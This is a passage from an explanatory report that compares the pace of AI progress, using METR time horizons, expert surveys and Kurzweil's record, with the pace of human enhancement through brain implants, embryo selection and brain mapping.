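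He graded his own predictions generously. He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counted this as true because people carried devices in their shirt pockets and pinned iPods to their blouses. He had also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, which was true if music players and cameras counted as portable computers.

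Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, organised an independent assessment, *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. Nine people rated them for him directly, and a second group did so through Youtopia, a volunteering website. He later repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 and 34 assessors, whose verdicts appear in Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* Luu separately checked Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions.

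| Who graded | What they graded | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 predictions for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 statements about 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 statements about 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's later volunteers | 105 statements about 2019 | 24% | 67% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list | 7% | Not stated |

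The scores depend on how graders divide the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. A grader who counts this as two predictions would mark one right and one wrong. Still, the accuracy rate Kurzweil gave himself is about twice the rate he got from the more generous group of volunteers. Armstrong thought that even 30% was far better than chance, because many of the predictions were quite specific, and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who was very poor at assessing himself.

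A reader who commented on Armstrong's results thought that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software. Speech recognition, translation during ordinary conversation and the wide use of neural networks all came roughly when he expected, or a few years late. Computer chips made of carbon nanotubes were still far off in 2020. The reader did not count correct forecasts in each category, but Kurzweil's chess forecast fits this impression. In the 1980s he predicted that a computer would defeat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997.

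The other forecast was about the human lifespan. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year, and that within ten years it would add more than a year every year. Anyone who lived to see that could, in principle, go on living indefinitely. Luu found that the actual gain at the time was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, much of it from countries catching up. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date from 2011 to 2029.

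### How fast AI is improving

AI forecasters now most often cite a trend from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert takes to complete tasks that the model has an even chance of completing.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times those who succeed. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits the curve p = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ) to the results. Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time, b sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, which is the human time at which p is one half.

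A model with a two-hour horizon usually needs much less than two hours for a task that takes a person two hours. It also can't do everything a person can do in two hours. METR's standard tasks are self-contained and have answers that software can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that are harder to judge. METR likens its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project.

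Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT; four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023; and three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models had reached 27 hours by November 2026 and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows roughly tenfold a year.

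*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, put growth before 2024 at only about threefold a year. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using much of their computing power for reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. Growth had not slowed by November.

If the horizon kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach about 27,000 hours by November 2029, or more than 13 years of full-time human work. If it doubled only every seven months, as METR used to estimate, it would reach about 950 hours, or half a working year. Kurzweil's 2029 date looks cautious if the faster growth continues, but uncertain at the slower rate.

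Statisticians have questioned how precise these numbers are. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty about how long humans take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimates also depend on which tasks METR chooses. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

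A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Extending the AI time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. This would make some earlier progress look faster than it was, but it is no reason to dismiss gains on tasks longer than 30 minutes.

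More seriously, the trend may not hold for ordinary work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations from METR's data greatly overstate what AI can do inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On that measure, the 50% horizon is at most a few hours, far short of 27 hours.

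But the same figures show rapid growth. In March the agents succeeded at 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks. By October they succeeded at 35% of tasks twice as long, so the length they could handle at a given success rate had more than doubled in seven months. At METR's rate, it would have doubled about twice. Naam finds that growth at an 80% success rate, which matters more for unsupervised use, was much slower than forecasters predicted.

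AI also remains weaker at tasks where good work is hard to define. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Choosing which experiments to run takes similar judgement, so this weakness could slow the feedback loop that Good described.

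The loop has nonetheless begun. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on 11 weeks its researchers spent at the company. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. Anthropic removed most of the evidence they considered most informative, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. A doubling of speed also does not show whether each improvement now leads to more than one further improvement, the condition for Yudkowsky's runaway.

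Vinge expected the Singularity between 2005 and 2030. Nothing close to it happened in the first half of that period, but some forecasters now think it may come early in the four years that remain. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the *AI 2027* scenario, as saying that the intelligence explosion will happen in 2027 after all. Many people dispute the premises of such forecasts, and even most of those who worry about AI takeover expect it to be years away. Still, Vinge's forecast has held up remarkably well for one made in 1993. Of his four routes, there has been this much measured progress only on the one in which a machine becomes superhumanly intelligent by itself.

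### What researchers expect

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some respondents when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, which AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, defined as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median date for a 50% chance was 2047. They asked others about the full automation of labour, when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people, and the median date for a 50% chance of this was 2116.

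Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. The 69-year gap between the forecasts for these two milestones shows how unstable such survey answers are. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, yet the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

Newer dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly questions a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with very good records in forecasting contests. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers April and May 2026, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical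 occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

The panellists estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and the year in which they would reach agreement if they did. The median expert gave an 80% chance and the year 2050, while superforecasters gave the same chance and 2047. The experts' probability of agreement by 2050 is therefore about 40%, which is the 80% multiplied by the even chance that agreement, if reached, would come by then. Of the experts, 57.5% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, as did 69.8% of the superforecasters.

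The panel's forecasts of near-term progress soon looked too low. METR also measures an 80% time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds four times out of five. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for an early version of one Anthropic model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that both groups had previously underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks.

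Other forecasters expect human-level AI much sooner. In a survey about progress in 2025, the median forecast for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030. Participants' forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmark scores but too low on AI companies' revenue, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Epoch AI describes the participants as roughly a group of junior AI professionals whose views are common in the AI safety community. Three quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that such AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their accuracy over one year counts in their favour, but it is weak evidence about how AI would treat people once it surpassed them.

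Estimates of extinction risk are particularly sensitive to how the question is asked. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes an earlier experiment by the institute in which people who answered in percentages gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100. When people answered in the form "1 in X", with examples of rare events to guide them, the estimate was 750,000 times lower, or about one in 15 million. A median of 5% in a survey may therefore reflect the answer format as much as respondents' considered beliefs.

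### Whether the Singularity is inevitable, or a religion

Fisher and Severini argue that people who call transformative AI inevitable are relying on a view of history that technical knowledge cannot establish. Calling it inevitable requires assuming that a machine can be truly intelligent, that past patterns of technological change will continue, and that progress will stay exponential. Bostrom says only that the outcome is likely, whereas Altman in 2021 called the future that technology would bring "unstoppable". Fisher and Severini add that belief in inevitability can be self-fulfilling by driving the competition that Vinge described.

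Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments about timing and used expert polls instead, but the experts may have got their expectations from the same writers. About 68% of respondents in the polls he used came from conferences that the pollsters ran.

Evidence that research productivity is falling also supports the sceptics. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that it halves about every 13 years because new ideas get harder to find. To keep overall progress steady, research effort must double in the same period. Hiring enough people to do that becomes expensive, but AI can now supply some of the labour. If it can supply enough, progress could speed up even as ideas keep getting harder to find.

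The objection shows that continued fast progress is not certain. Governments could halt AI development, and METR's trend would then stop, however smooth it had been. But a forecast can be right even if the outcome was never inevitable. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu argued that AI trained on human behaviour would not perform better than humans. Kinniment and colleagues report that models now usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted METR's coding and optimisation tasks. Events since 2024 have made fast progress more credible.

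Critics have also called the Singularity a religious idea, and they can cite Kurzweil's own statements. When a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." He also extends his law back to the Big Bang, calls the Singularity our "destiny" and expects intelligence to eventually saturate the universe.

The resemblance to religion helps explain why the idea attracts people, but it does not show whether the forecasts are true. Kurzweil's forecast that a computer would beat the chess champion by 1998 could have failed. Extrapolation can also go badly wrong without a religious motive. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the growth of coal production, predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. The comparison to religion is a stronger criticism of the promise of endless life, whose date Kurzweil has postponed by more years than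 have passed since he first set it.

### Why AI forecasts do not date human enhancement

Most of what Kurzweil and Vinge got right concerns machines. The surveys are also about machines, with human performance as the benchmark for AI to surpass. Grace and colleagues asked when "unaided" AI would outperform human workers. The Forecasting Research Institute compared AI with professionals as of 2025, so a person enhanced by 2040 would not count. Of its experts, 72.7% think AI will make people better at solving problems, but a useful tool could do that without raising anyone's abilities beyond the present human range.

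Kurzweil could reply that the forecasts are connected, because advanced AI would do the research that makes merging possible. This may well happen, but his timetable already puts the merger 16 years after human-level AI. The gap will be longer if current progress brings human-level AI sooner and medical testing delays the merger. Estimates of how fast enhancement itself is progressing have to come from laboratories and clinics.

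METR measures tasks by how long they take an unenhanced person, which gives a rough sense of how much enhancement people would need to keep up with AI. If enhancement let everyone work twice as fast, a task that takes 27 hours today would take 13.5, and every AI system's time horizon would halve. At the present rate of progress, AI systems would regain their earlier time horizons in 3.6 months. If people became ten times faster, this would take about a year.

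## Laboratory and clinical evidence on enhancing humans

No implant, gene or emulation has yet made a healthy person substantially more intelligent, so nobody can chart progress in human enhancement as METR does for AI, by giving people and AI systems the same tasks. Most of the effort has gone into brain-computer interfaces, embryo selection and uploading. Implants have let some paralysed people speak and use a computer again. Companies sell embryo selection for intelligence, but the resulting children are too young to test. Work towards uploading has produced a wiring map of a fly's brain.

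### How an implant reads the brain

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. An electrode very close to a neuron picks up its spikes, and software counts how many arrive in each fraction of a second. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, according to Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts*. A surgical robot places the threads in the motor cortex, which controls movement.

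A decoder turns the counts into commands. Engineers train it by asking the user to try to move a paralysed hand towards targets on a screen. One neuron might fire 40 times a second when the user tries to move right and 10 times when they try to move left, while another does the reverse. The simplest decoder gives each neuron a weight and adds up the weighted counts to get the cursor's speed and direction. Speech decoders similarly estimate which sounds the person is trying to make, and a language model then picks the most likely words.

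The signals drift as electrodes shift and neurons change their behaviour, so a decoder gradually gets worse. Neuralink's users have had to spend an average of 55 minutes a week recalibrating theirs, according to Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026).

### What patients can do with implants

Neuralink operated on its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, in January 2024. Within weeks, some of the threads pulled back from his brain, and engineers had to change how the software processed the remaining signals. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), compiled from the company's own publications, reports a better signal in 18 of the next 20 participants and no serious adverse effects from the device. Silverman's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (2026) reports that more than 30 people had taken part by November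 2026. Musk had predicted in July 2024 that a thousand patients would have the implant by 2026, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*. Across all companies' trials, only about a hundred people worldwide have received an implanted interface, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026).

Researchers score cursor control in bits per second. Someone who correctly chose one of 1,024 equally likely targets every second would score 10 bits per second, because 1,024 is 2 to the tenth power. In 2017 a Stanford team reported scores of 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 for three patients, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant*. In October 2026 one Neuralink participant reached 11.32, beating the company's previous record of 10.39.

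Progress in typing and speech is easier to judge because the results are in words. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, cite one implant that decoded imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute and another that decoded attempted speech at 62 words a minute. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a system, tested in two people, that reads attempted finger movements on an imaginary keyboard. Neuralink's latest speech result comes from one participant in the first week of use, according to *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026).

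| What the user attempts | People behind the result | Words per minute | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting (2021) | 1 | 18 | Not stated |
| Finger movements on a keyboard | The faster of 2 | 22 | 1.6% |
| Ten finger movements, one letter each (Neuralink) | Not stated | Up to 40 | Not stated |
| Speech (Stanford, 2023) | 1 | 62 | 24% |
| Speech (University of California, San Francisco, 2023) | 1 | 78 | 25% |
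| Speech (Neuralink, 2026) | 1 | 75 | 5.8% |
| Advanced typist, no implant | – | 120 | – |
| Comfortable narration, no implant | – | 160 | – |

Speech implants make far fewer mistakes now than in 2023, though their speed is about the same. Accuracy matters more than speed to someone trying to hold a conversation. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis reported that a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, had used a speech implant for more than eight months, speaking roughly 32 words a minute with about 97% of them correct.

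These systems mostly decode attempts to move the mouth or hand. Neuroscience News reports that a Stanford group has also decoded words that people only imagined saying. To stop the device from broadcasting private thoughts, the group had it start translating only after the user silently recited a password.

Other companies have made different trade-offs between risk and signal quality. Synchron threads its device through a vein, which avoids opening the skull but leaves the electrodes further from individual neurons. Its six-patient American trial reported no device-related deaths or lasting disability after a year. Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports a rate of more than 200 bits per second for the company's implant, over 20 times Neuralink's initial figure. Paradromics played tones to sheep and decoded them from the animals' auditory cortex. The result indicates how much information the hardware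 can pick up, but no person has communicated at anything like that speed. In late 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed Paradromics to begin a small speech trial in people.

In March 2026 China's regulator approved the sale of NEO, an implant from the Chinese company Neuracle that lets people paralysed by spinal injuries grasp objects with a robotic glove. Neuralink is still running trials. In November 2026 the FDA allowed it to run LINK, a "pivotal" trial, which can support an application to market a device, in Americans with severe paralysis from ALS. Participants must have little or no use of their hands and should expect to commit about 24 months, according to unwire.hk's *Neuralink 腦機試驗獲批 首評估「漸凍症」患者長用操控電腦* (2026), and the FDA may then need another 12 to 18 months to review the results. If Neuralink waits for the first participants to finish before applying, it could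 not sell the implant before about the end of 2029.

### Restoring an ability or raising one

Neuralink says its cursor record exceeds the performance of most able-bodied people, which is the nearest any interface company has come to claiming an enhancement. The comparison depends heavily on the test. Neuralink puts an average able-bodied person with a mouse at 8 to 10 bits per second. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people using a mouse scored 4.8 to 6.4 on different tasks. Zheng and Meister list 10 to 12 for the best performance in laboratory motor tasks.

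Even if the claim is right, it applies only to pointing. A healthy person who had the brain surgery might gain one or two bits per second over using a mouse, but would be no better at deciding where to point. Nobody has tested this in a healthy volunteer.

A stronger candidate for cognitive enhancement is a memory experiment published by a Wake Forest team in 2018. Eight people with epilepsy already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region needed for forming memories, so that doctors could locate their seizures. The researchers recorded the firing patterns that accompanied successful memorising, then stimulated the same region with similar patterns. Scores on memory tasks rose by about 35%. But epilepsy often damages memory, so the experiment could not show whether stimulation would help a healthy brain.

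Putting information into the brain has proved harder than reading it out. Neuralink's vision implant, Blindsight, sends signals from a camera to the visual cortex, but the company has tested it only in monkeys. Zheng and Meister wrote in 2024 that every patient with an electrode implant in the retina had remained legally blind. A newer retinal chip, PRIMA, has produced better results. In a European trial published in 2025, 26 of the 32 patients who completed a year could read noticeably smaller letters than before, though they still see far less than a sighted person does.

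Merger would need inputs much richer than these. Jiang (2026) argues in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that even perfect stimulation could not upload a physical skill like a file. A pianist's brain activity fits that pianist's hands, muscles, hearing and habits of correcting errors. The same activity copied into someone else would produce the wrong movements until that person practised, but stimulation might speed up the practice. Jiang leaves open whether purely factual knowledge could be uploaded more directly.

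Some patients would welcome enhancement as well as restored function. *From a surgeon's stroke to a third hemisphere*, an article on implant design, describes Dr. G., a retired surgeon who hoped to talk easily with his family again. When asked whether he would accept a device that gave him superhuman abilities, he cheerfully said yes.

### Interfaces for people who will not have surgery

Anyone hoping to enhance healthy people has a strong reason to avoid surgery to implant electrodes, but existing devices that don't require it perform poorly. One of them, Brainfingers, reached only 0.3 to 0.5 bits per second in a comparison with a computer mouse. Bone and skin weaken the brain's electrical signals before they reach a sensor outside the head.

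Several companies are trying ultrasound. High-frequency sound bounces off moving red blood cells, which shows where blood is flowing, and blood flow rises where neurons have been active. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) presents a detailed three-dimensional image of blood vessels in a living person's brain, taken through the skull. It argues that a general interface has to observe most of the brain, whereas a thousand electrodes capture at most 0.001% of it. Imaging blood vessels is still far from decoding thoughts. Blood flow also takes a second or more to respond to neural activity, a serious limitation for a device meant to make people faster.

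Merge Labs, which Altman backs, has raised $252 million. When it launched in January 2026, the company said it wanted to connect to neurons with molecules instead of electrodes and carry signals with ultrasound and similar methods. It has not said which medical or commercial uses it will offer. Its founders include researchers from a non-profit that had used ultrasound to detect brain signals related to hearing in people with head injuries. Another company with the same origins, Bridge Neurotech, began enrolling people for its first study in October 2026 and says it wants to expand human capabilities as well as restore them.

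In September 2026 Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a start-up that plans to deliver magnetically controlled nanoparticles to the brain through the nose, according to International Business Times' *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface*. This approach is closer to his own forecasts. The headset Subsense displayed at the announcement was a non-working mock-up.

### Ten bits per second

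Musk wants a faster link between people and computers, but Zheng and Meister think the brain itself is the slow part. They estimate that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits of information per second, whatever the task.

They count how many meaningfully different things a person could do in the next second. An advanced typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. Because English is so predictable, each character carries only about one bit, and the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Meister told The Transmitter that this amounts to choosing among roughly a thousand possible strings of letters each second. Hitting a key a little harder does not count, because it leaves the text unchanged.

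People process information slowly even when they hardly move, so slow fingers do not explain the limit. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and solve it from memory. One record holder needed about 5.5 seconds to study the scramble, during which he hardly moved. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he absorbed about 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second. A champion who memorised a shuffled deck of cards managed about 18 bits per second, and a memoriser of binary digits about 5. These rates are far below the senses' intake of around a billion bits per second.

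Zheng and Meister predicted that a direct link between Musk's brain and a computer would also carry about 10 bits per second, and that he could use a telephone instead. Neuralink's record of 11.32 bits per second fits this prediction well, but it is a weak test because the implant reads the part of the brain that plans movements. It would probably show the same limit even if faster thoughts existed elsewhere in the brain.

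The estimate depends on the unit of measurement. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) gives about 39 bits per second for speech measured in sounds and 13 measured in words. Zheng and Meister's own table lists 28 to 45 for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects over half a second. "Tens of bits" would describe the evidence better than "ten", but a factor of five makes little difference compared with the megabit per second Musk hopes for.

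*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises a more basic objection from the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski. They say the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which involves most of the neurons in the central nervous system. Standing up or recovering from a trip takes constant corrections. A calculation by Angle in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* supports them. Describing 14 major joint groups, each in one of ten positions, ten times a second, takes about 465 bits per second.

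Sauerbrei nevertheless told The New York Times (2024) that he found the argument about conscious tasks nearly airtight. Conscious tasks are the ones that matter for merging with AI. A link that carried thousands of bits of unconscious muscle control might give someone a superb robotic arm, but it would not help them keep up with an AI's reasoning.

Jiang calls it an open empirical question whether there is a faster stream of thought that never reaches behaviour, but gives a reason to doubt that tapping it would help much. The brain prepares many words and actions that a person then rejects. An implant could read all of them, but they would not be what the person wanted to say until the person had chosen them, and choosing happens at the slow speed. More electrodes would reduce errors and help software guess the next word, but after that the user's own decisions would limit the speed.

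Angle, who heads Paradromics and so has an interest in fast implants, accepts that people make decisions at tens of bits per second. But he argues that experience matters too, and that a blind person who wants to see their children's faces would not be satisfied with a verbal description. He also points out that Hamlet spent a whole soliloquy on a choice between two options, which is one bit by Zheng and Meister's measure.

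Hamlet's case shows that bit rate is a poor measure of a decision's importance. At 10 bits per second, an eight-hour working day yields 288,000 bits, or 36 kilobytes. That is enough for a typist to write 57,600 words, and a good general could direct an army with fewer. Neuralink has connected its implant to Grok, an AI agent that can operate a computer, and a participant with ALS can now give it a task by silently speaking a command. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) notes that only one participant has tried the prototype and that the company has published no figures on its reliability. But such an agent can do hours of work from a few bits of instruction, so a slow link may be adequate for giving orders.

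Reading speed limits how much of the results a person can check, and a better implant would not let anyone read faster. At 45 bits per second, the top of Zheng and Meister's range for reading, a person could read about 260,000 words in eight hours. A team of AI agents can write far more than that.

### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection requires no connection to the brain, because parents choose among embryos whose brains would develop slightly differently. A couple using IVF has several embryos tested. For each, a company adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait such as IQ, and the couple chooses the embryo with the highest score for implantation.

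The expected gain over picking at random is

gain = i × r × 15 / √2

Here i is how many standard deviations above the embryos' average the best one should score, and r is the correlation between the predictor and IQ. The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ in the population. The formula divides by √2, or 1.41, because embryos from the same parents have about half the genetic variance of unrelated people. For ten embryos, i is 1.54. If r is 0.3, the gain is 1.54 × 0.3 × 15 / 1.41, or about 4.9 points.

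| Embryos to choose from | r = 0.2 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 5.3 | 8.0 | 10.6 |

The real gain is likely to be smaller. Parents with variants linked to long schooling also tend to give their children more books and better schools. These advantages can make a predictor more accurate when comparing children from different families, but they don't help it compare embryos from the same couple. If these advantages accounted for a third of the correlation, the gain from ten embryos would fall from 4.9 points to 3.3. Many couples also have fewer than ten usable embryos, and the one with the highest score may not lead to a birth. A 2019 study in the journal *Cell* estimated a realistic gain of about 2.5 points.

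Companies have been more optimistic. In 2024 The Guardian reported that staff at Heliospect were promising prospective clients more than six IQ points. Two American companies, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight, began openly offering IQ predictions for embryos in 2025, for about $6,000 to $50,000. Under the formula, gaining six points from ten embryos requires a correlation of at least 0.37 among siblings, after removing the effects of family background. With a hundred embryos, which few couples will ever have, the required correlation falls to 0.23.

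No company can yet show that the children are more intelligent, because they are babies or have not been born. Even a gain of ten IQ points would leave nearly all of them within the present human range. The much larger gains in Bostrom's account depend on iterated embryo selection, which would require making eggs and sperm from ordinary cells. In 2025 a team in Oregon made 82 human eggs using the nuclei of skin cells. About 9% developed for six days after fertilisation, all with abnormal chromosomes.

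Even if someone solved those problems tomorrow, the children would need two decades or more to become researchers, and faster science would not shorten that time.

### Mapping and emulating brains

Uploading would begin with a complete wiring map of the brain, or connectome. The first connectome, published in 1986, covered the 302 neurons of a tiny worm. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published one of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections.

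Mammalian brains are much harder to map. In 2025 the MICrONS project mapped one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. Researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, then cut the tissue into about 28,000 slices and imaged them with electron microscopes. The images showed more than 200,000 cells and 523 million connections, and took up 1,600 terabytes. A human brain is about 1.2 million times larger than the sample, so imaging one at the same resolution would produce nearly two billion terabytes of data.

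Most of that data is images, and the finished description of the brain could be far smaller. Zheng and Meister calculate that recording the strength of every connection in a human brain would take at most 50 terabytes. They also estimate that a person would learn less than four gigabytes in a hundred years of non-stop memorising. But nobody knows how to extract those few gigabytes without first imaging the whole brain.

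A wiring map also omits much of what makes a brain work. It shows which neurons connect but only roughly how strongly, and it does not show how each neuron responds to its inputs or how connections change with experience. It also leaves out the effects of chemicals that spread through brain tissue. In the retina, for example, a change in dopamine concentration alters the electrical connections between neurons, which changes how the whole visual field is processed. Two eyes with identical wiring could therefore work differently. Scientists have had the worm's wiring for 40 years and still cannot reproduce everything the worm does.

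Wiring alone can nevertheless explain a surprising amount. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of the fly brain from its connectome, using the same simple rules for every neuron. It correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming. In March 2026 a start-up, Eon Systems, connected a model of this kind to a simulated fly body that walked, groomed and fed. Some of the company's supporters called this an upload, which is too generous, because ready-made software controlled the details of the body's movements and the model did not copy what any particular fly had learned. The missing learning matters most, since a person would want an upload to keep their memories.

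The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Niccolò Zanichelli and colleagues, divides brain emulation into recording brain activity, mapping the wiring and building models. MICrONS made progress by recording activity and mapping wiring in the same piece of tissue, which lets researchers check whether a model built from the wiring produces the recorded activity. Nobody has done this for a whole mammalian brain, and the best methods for recording single neurons reach only a small part of a human one.

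### What AI is speeding up

Kurzweil's best reply to this slow record is that advanced AI will do the research. AI is already helping with brain interfaces. Neuralink trained models on more than 50,000 hours of brain recordings, most of them without labels for what the user was trying to do. The models learned patterns that stay stable while the raw signals drift. For some users this cut calibration from ten minutes a day to ten minutes a week, and one experiment succeeded with a decoder calibrated about 20 months earlier. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports that engineers also transferred a model from one participant to another with 99% of its settings unchanged, and it outperformed the second participant's existing decoder.

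AI has made an even bigger difference to brain mapping. Software traced the fly's neurons through millions of images, and people then spent about 33 person-years correcting its mistakes. Tracing everything by hand would have been impractical. Embryo predictors depend more on how many people have had both their DNA and their intelligence tested, and better software can't make up for a shortage of that data.

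All of this speeds up computation, but most routes to enhancement also involve waiting. Suppose a new implant takes ten years, five for research and five for following patients to see whether it is safe. If AI made the research ten times faster, the project would still take five and a half years. Simulations might eventually replace some of the follow-up, but regulators would first want evidence that the simulations were accurate, which would also take years to collect.

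### Comparing the pace of enhancement with the pace of AI

The quantities below measure very different things, so only their rates of growth are comparable.

| Measure | Change | Approximate doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| AI time horizon (METR) | Up to 27 hours by November 2026 | 3.6 months |
| Cursor control with an implant | 3.7 bits per second in 2017 to 11.32 in 2026 | 6 years |
| Neurons in a complete wiring map | 302 in 1986 to 139,255 in 2024 | 4 years |
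| IQ gain from choosing among ten embryos | Up to about 5 points per generation | None |

The table makes the implants look better than they are, because their users started far below normal ability and much of the gain came from catching up with people who use a mouse. If Zheng and Meister are right, cursor control will soon level off, because another doubling would take it to about 23 bits per second, roughly twice the best score in their list of laboratory motor tasks.

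Wiring maps have no such ceiling before they reach the human brain. Its 86 billion neurons are about 620,000 times the fly's total, or a little over 19 doublings. At four years per doubling, a human map would be finished around the turn of the next century. That estimate is unreliable because it rests on two data points and progress has been uneven. The largest complete brain map published in 2023, of a fly larva, had only about 3,000 neurons. If the number doubled every year, a human map would arrive in the mid-2040s, close to Kurzweil's date for the merger. Building a working emulation from it would take longer.

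After two years of participation in the LINK trial and 12 to 18 months of review, Neuralink would have permission to sell a device that lets people with ALS control a computer about as well as their doctors do. If METR's trend continued over those 36 to 42 months, AI time horizons would grow by a factor of between about 1,000 and 3,000.

AI could still speed up this research. Uploading could speed up the most, because researchers can scan and model a preserved brain without waiting for a patient to heal or a child to grow up. A system that could run laboratories and solve the modelling problems might do decades of this work in a few years. It would have to be far more capable than today's AI, so people would have to trust it before any of them had been enhanced enough to check its work.

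## Experiments and workplace evidence on people combined with AI

Many people already combine their intelligence with AI's through a screen and keyboard. If a person and an AI together do better than the AI alone, anyone who wants good results has a reason to keep the person involved. If the AI does better alone, a person may still have the final say, but the results will be worse, and competitors who let the AI decide will tend to get ahead.

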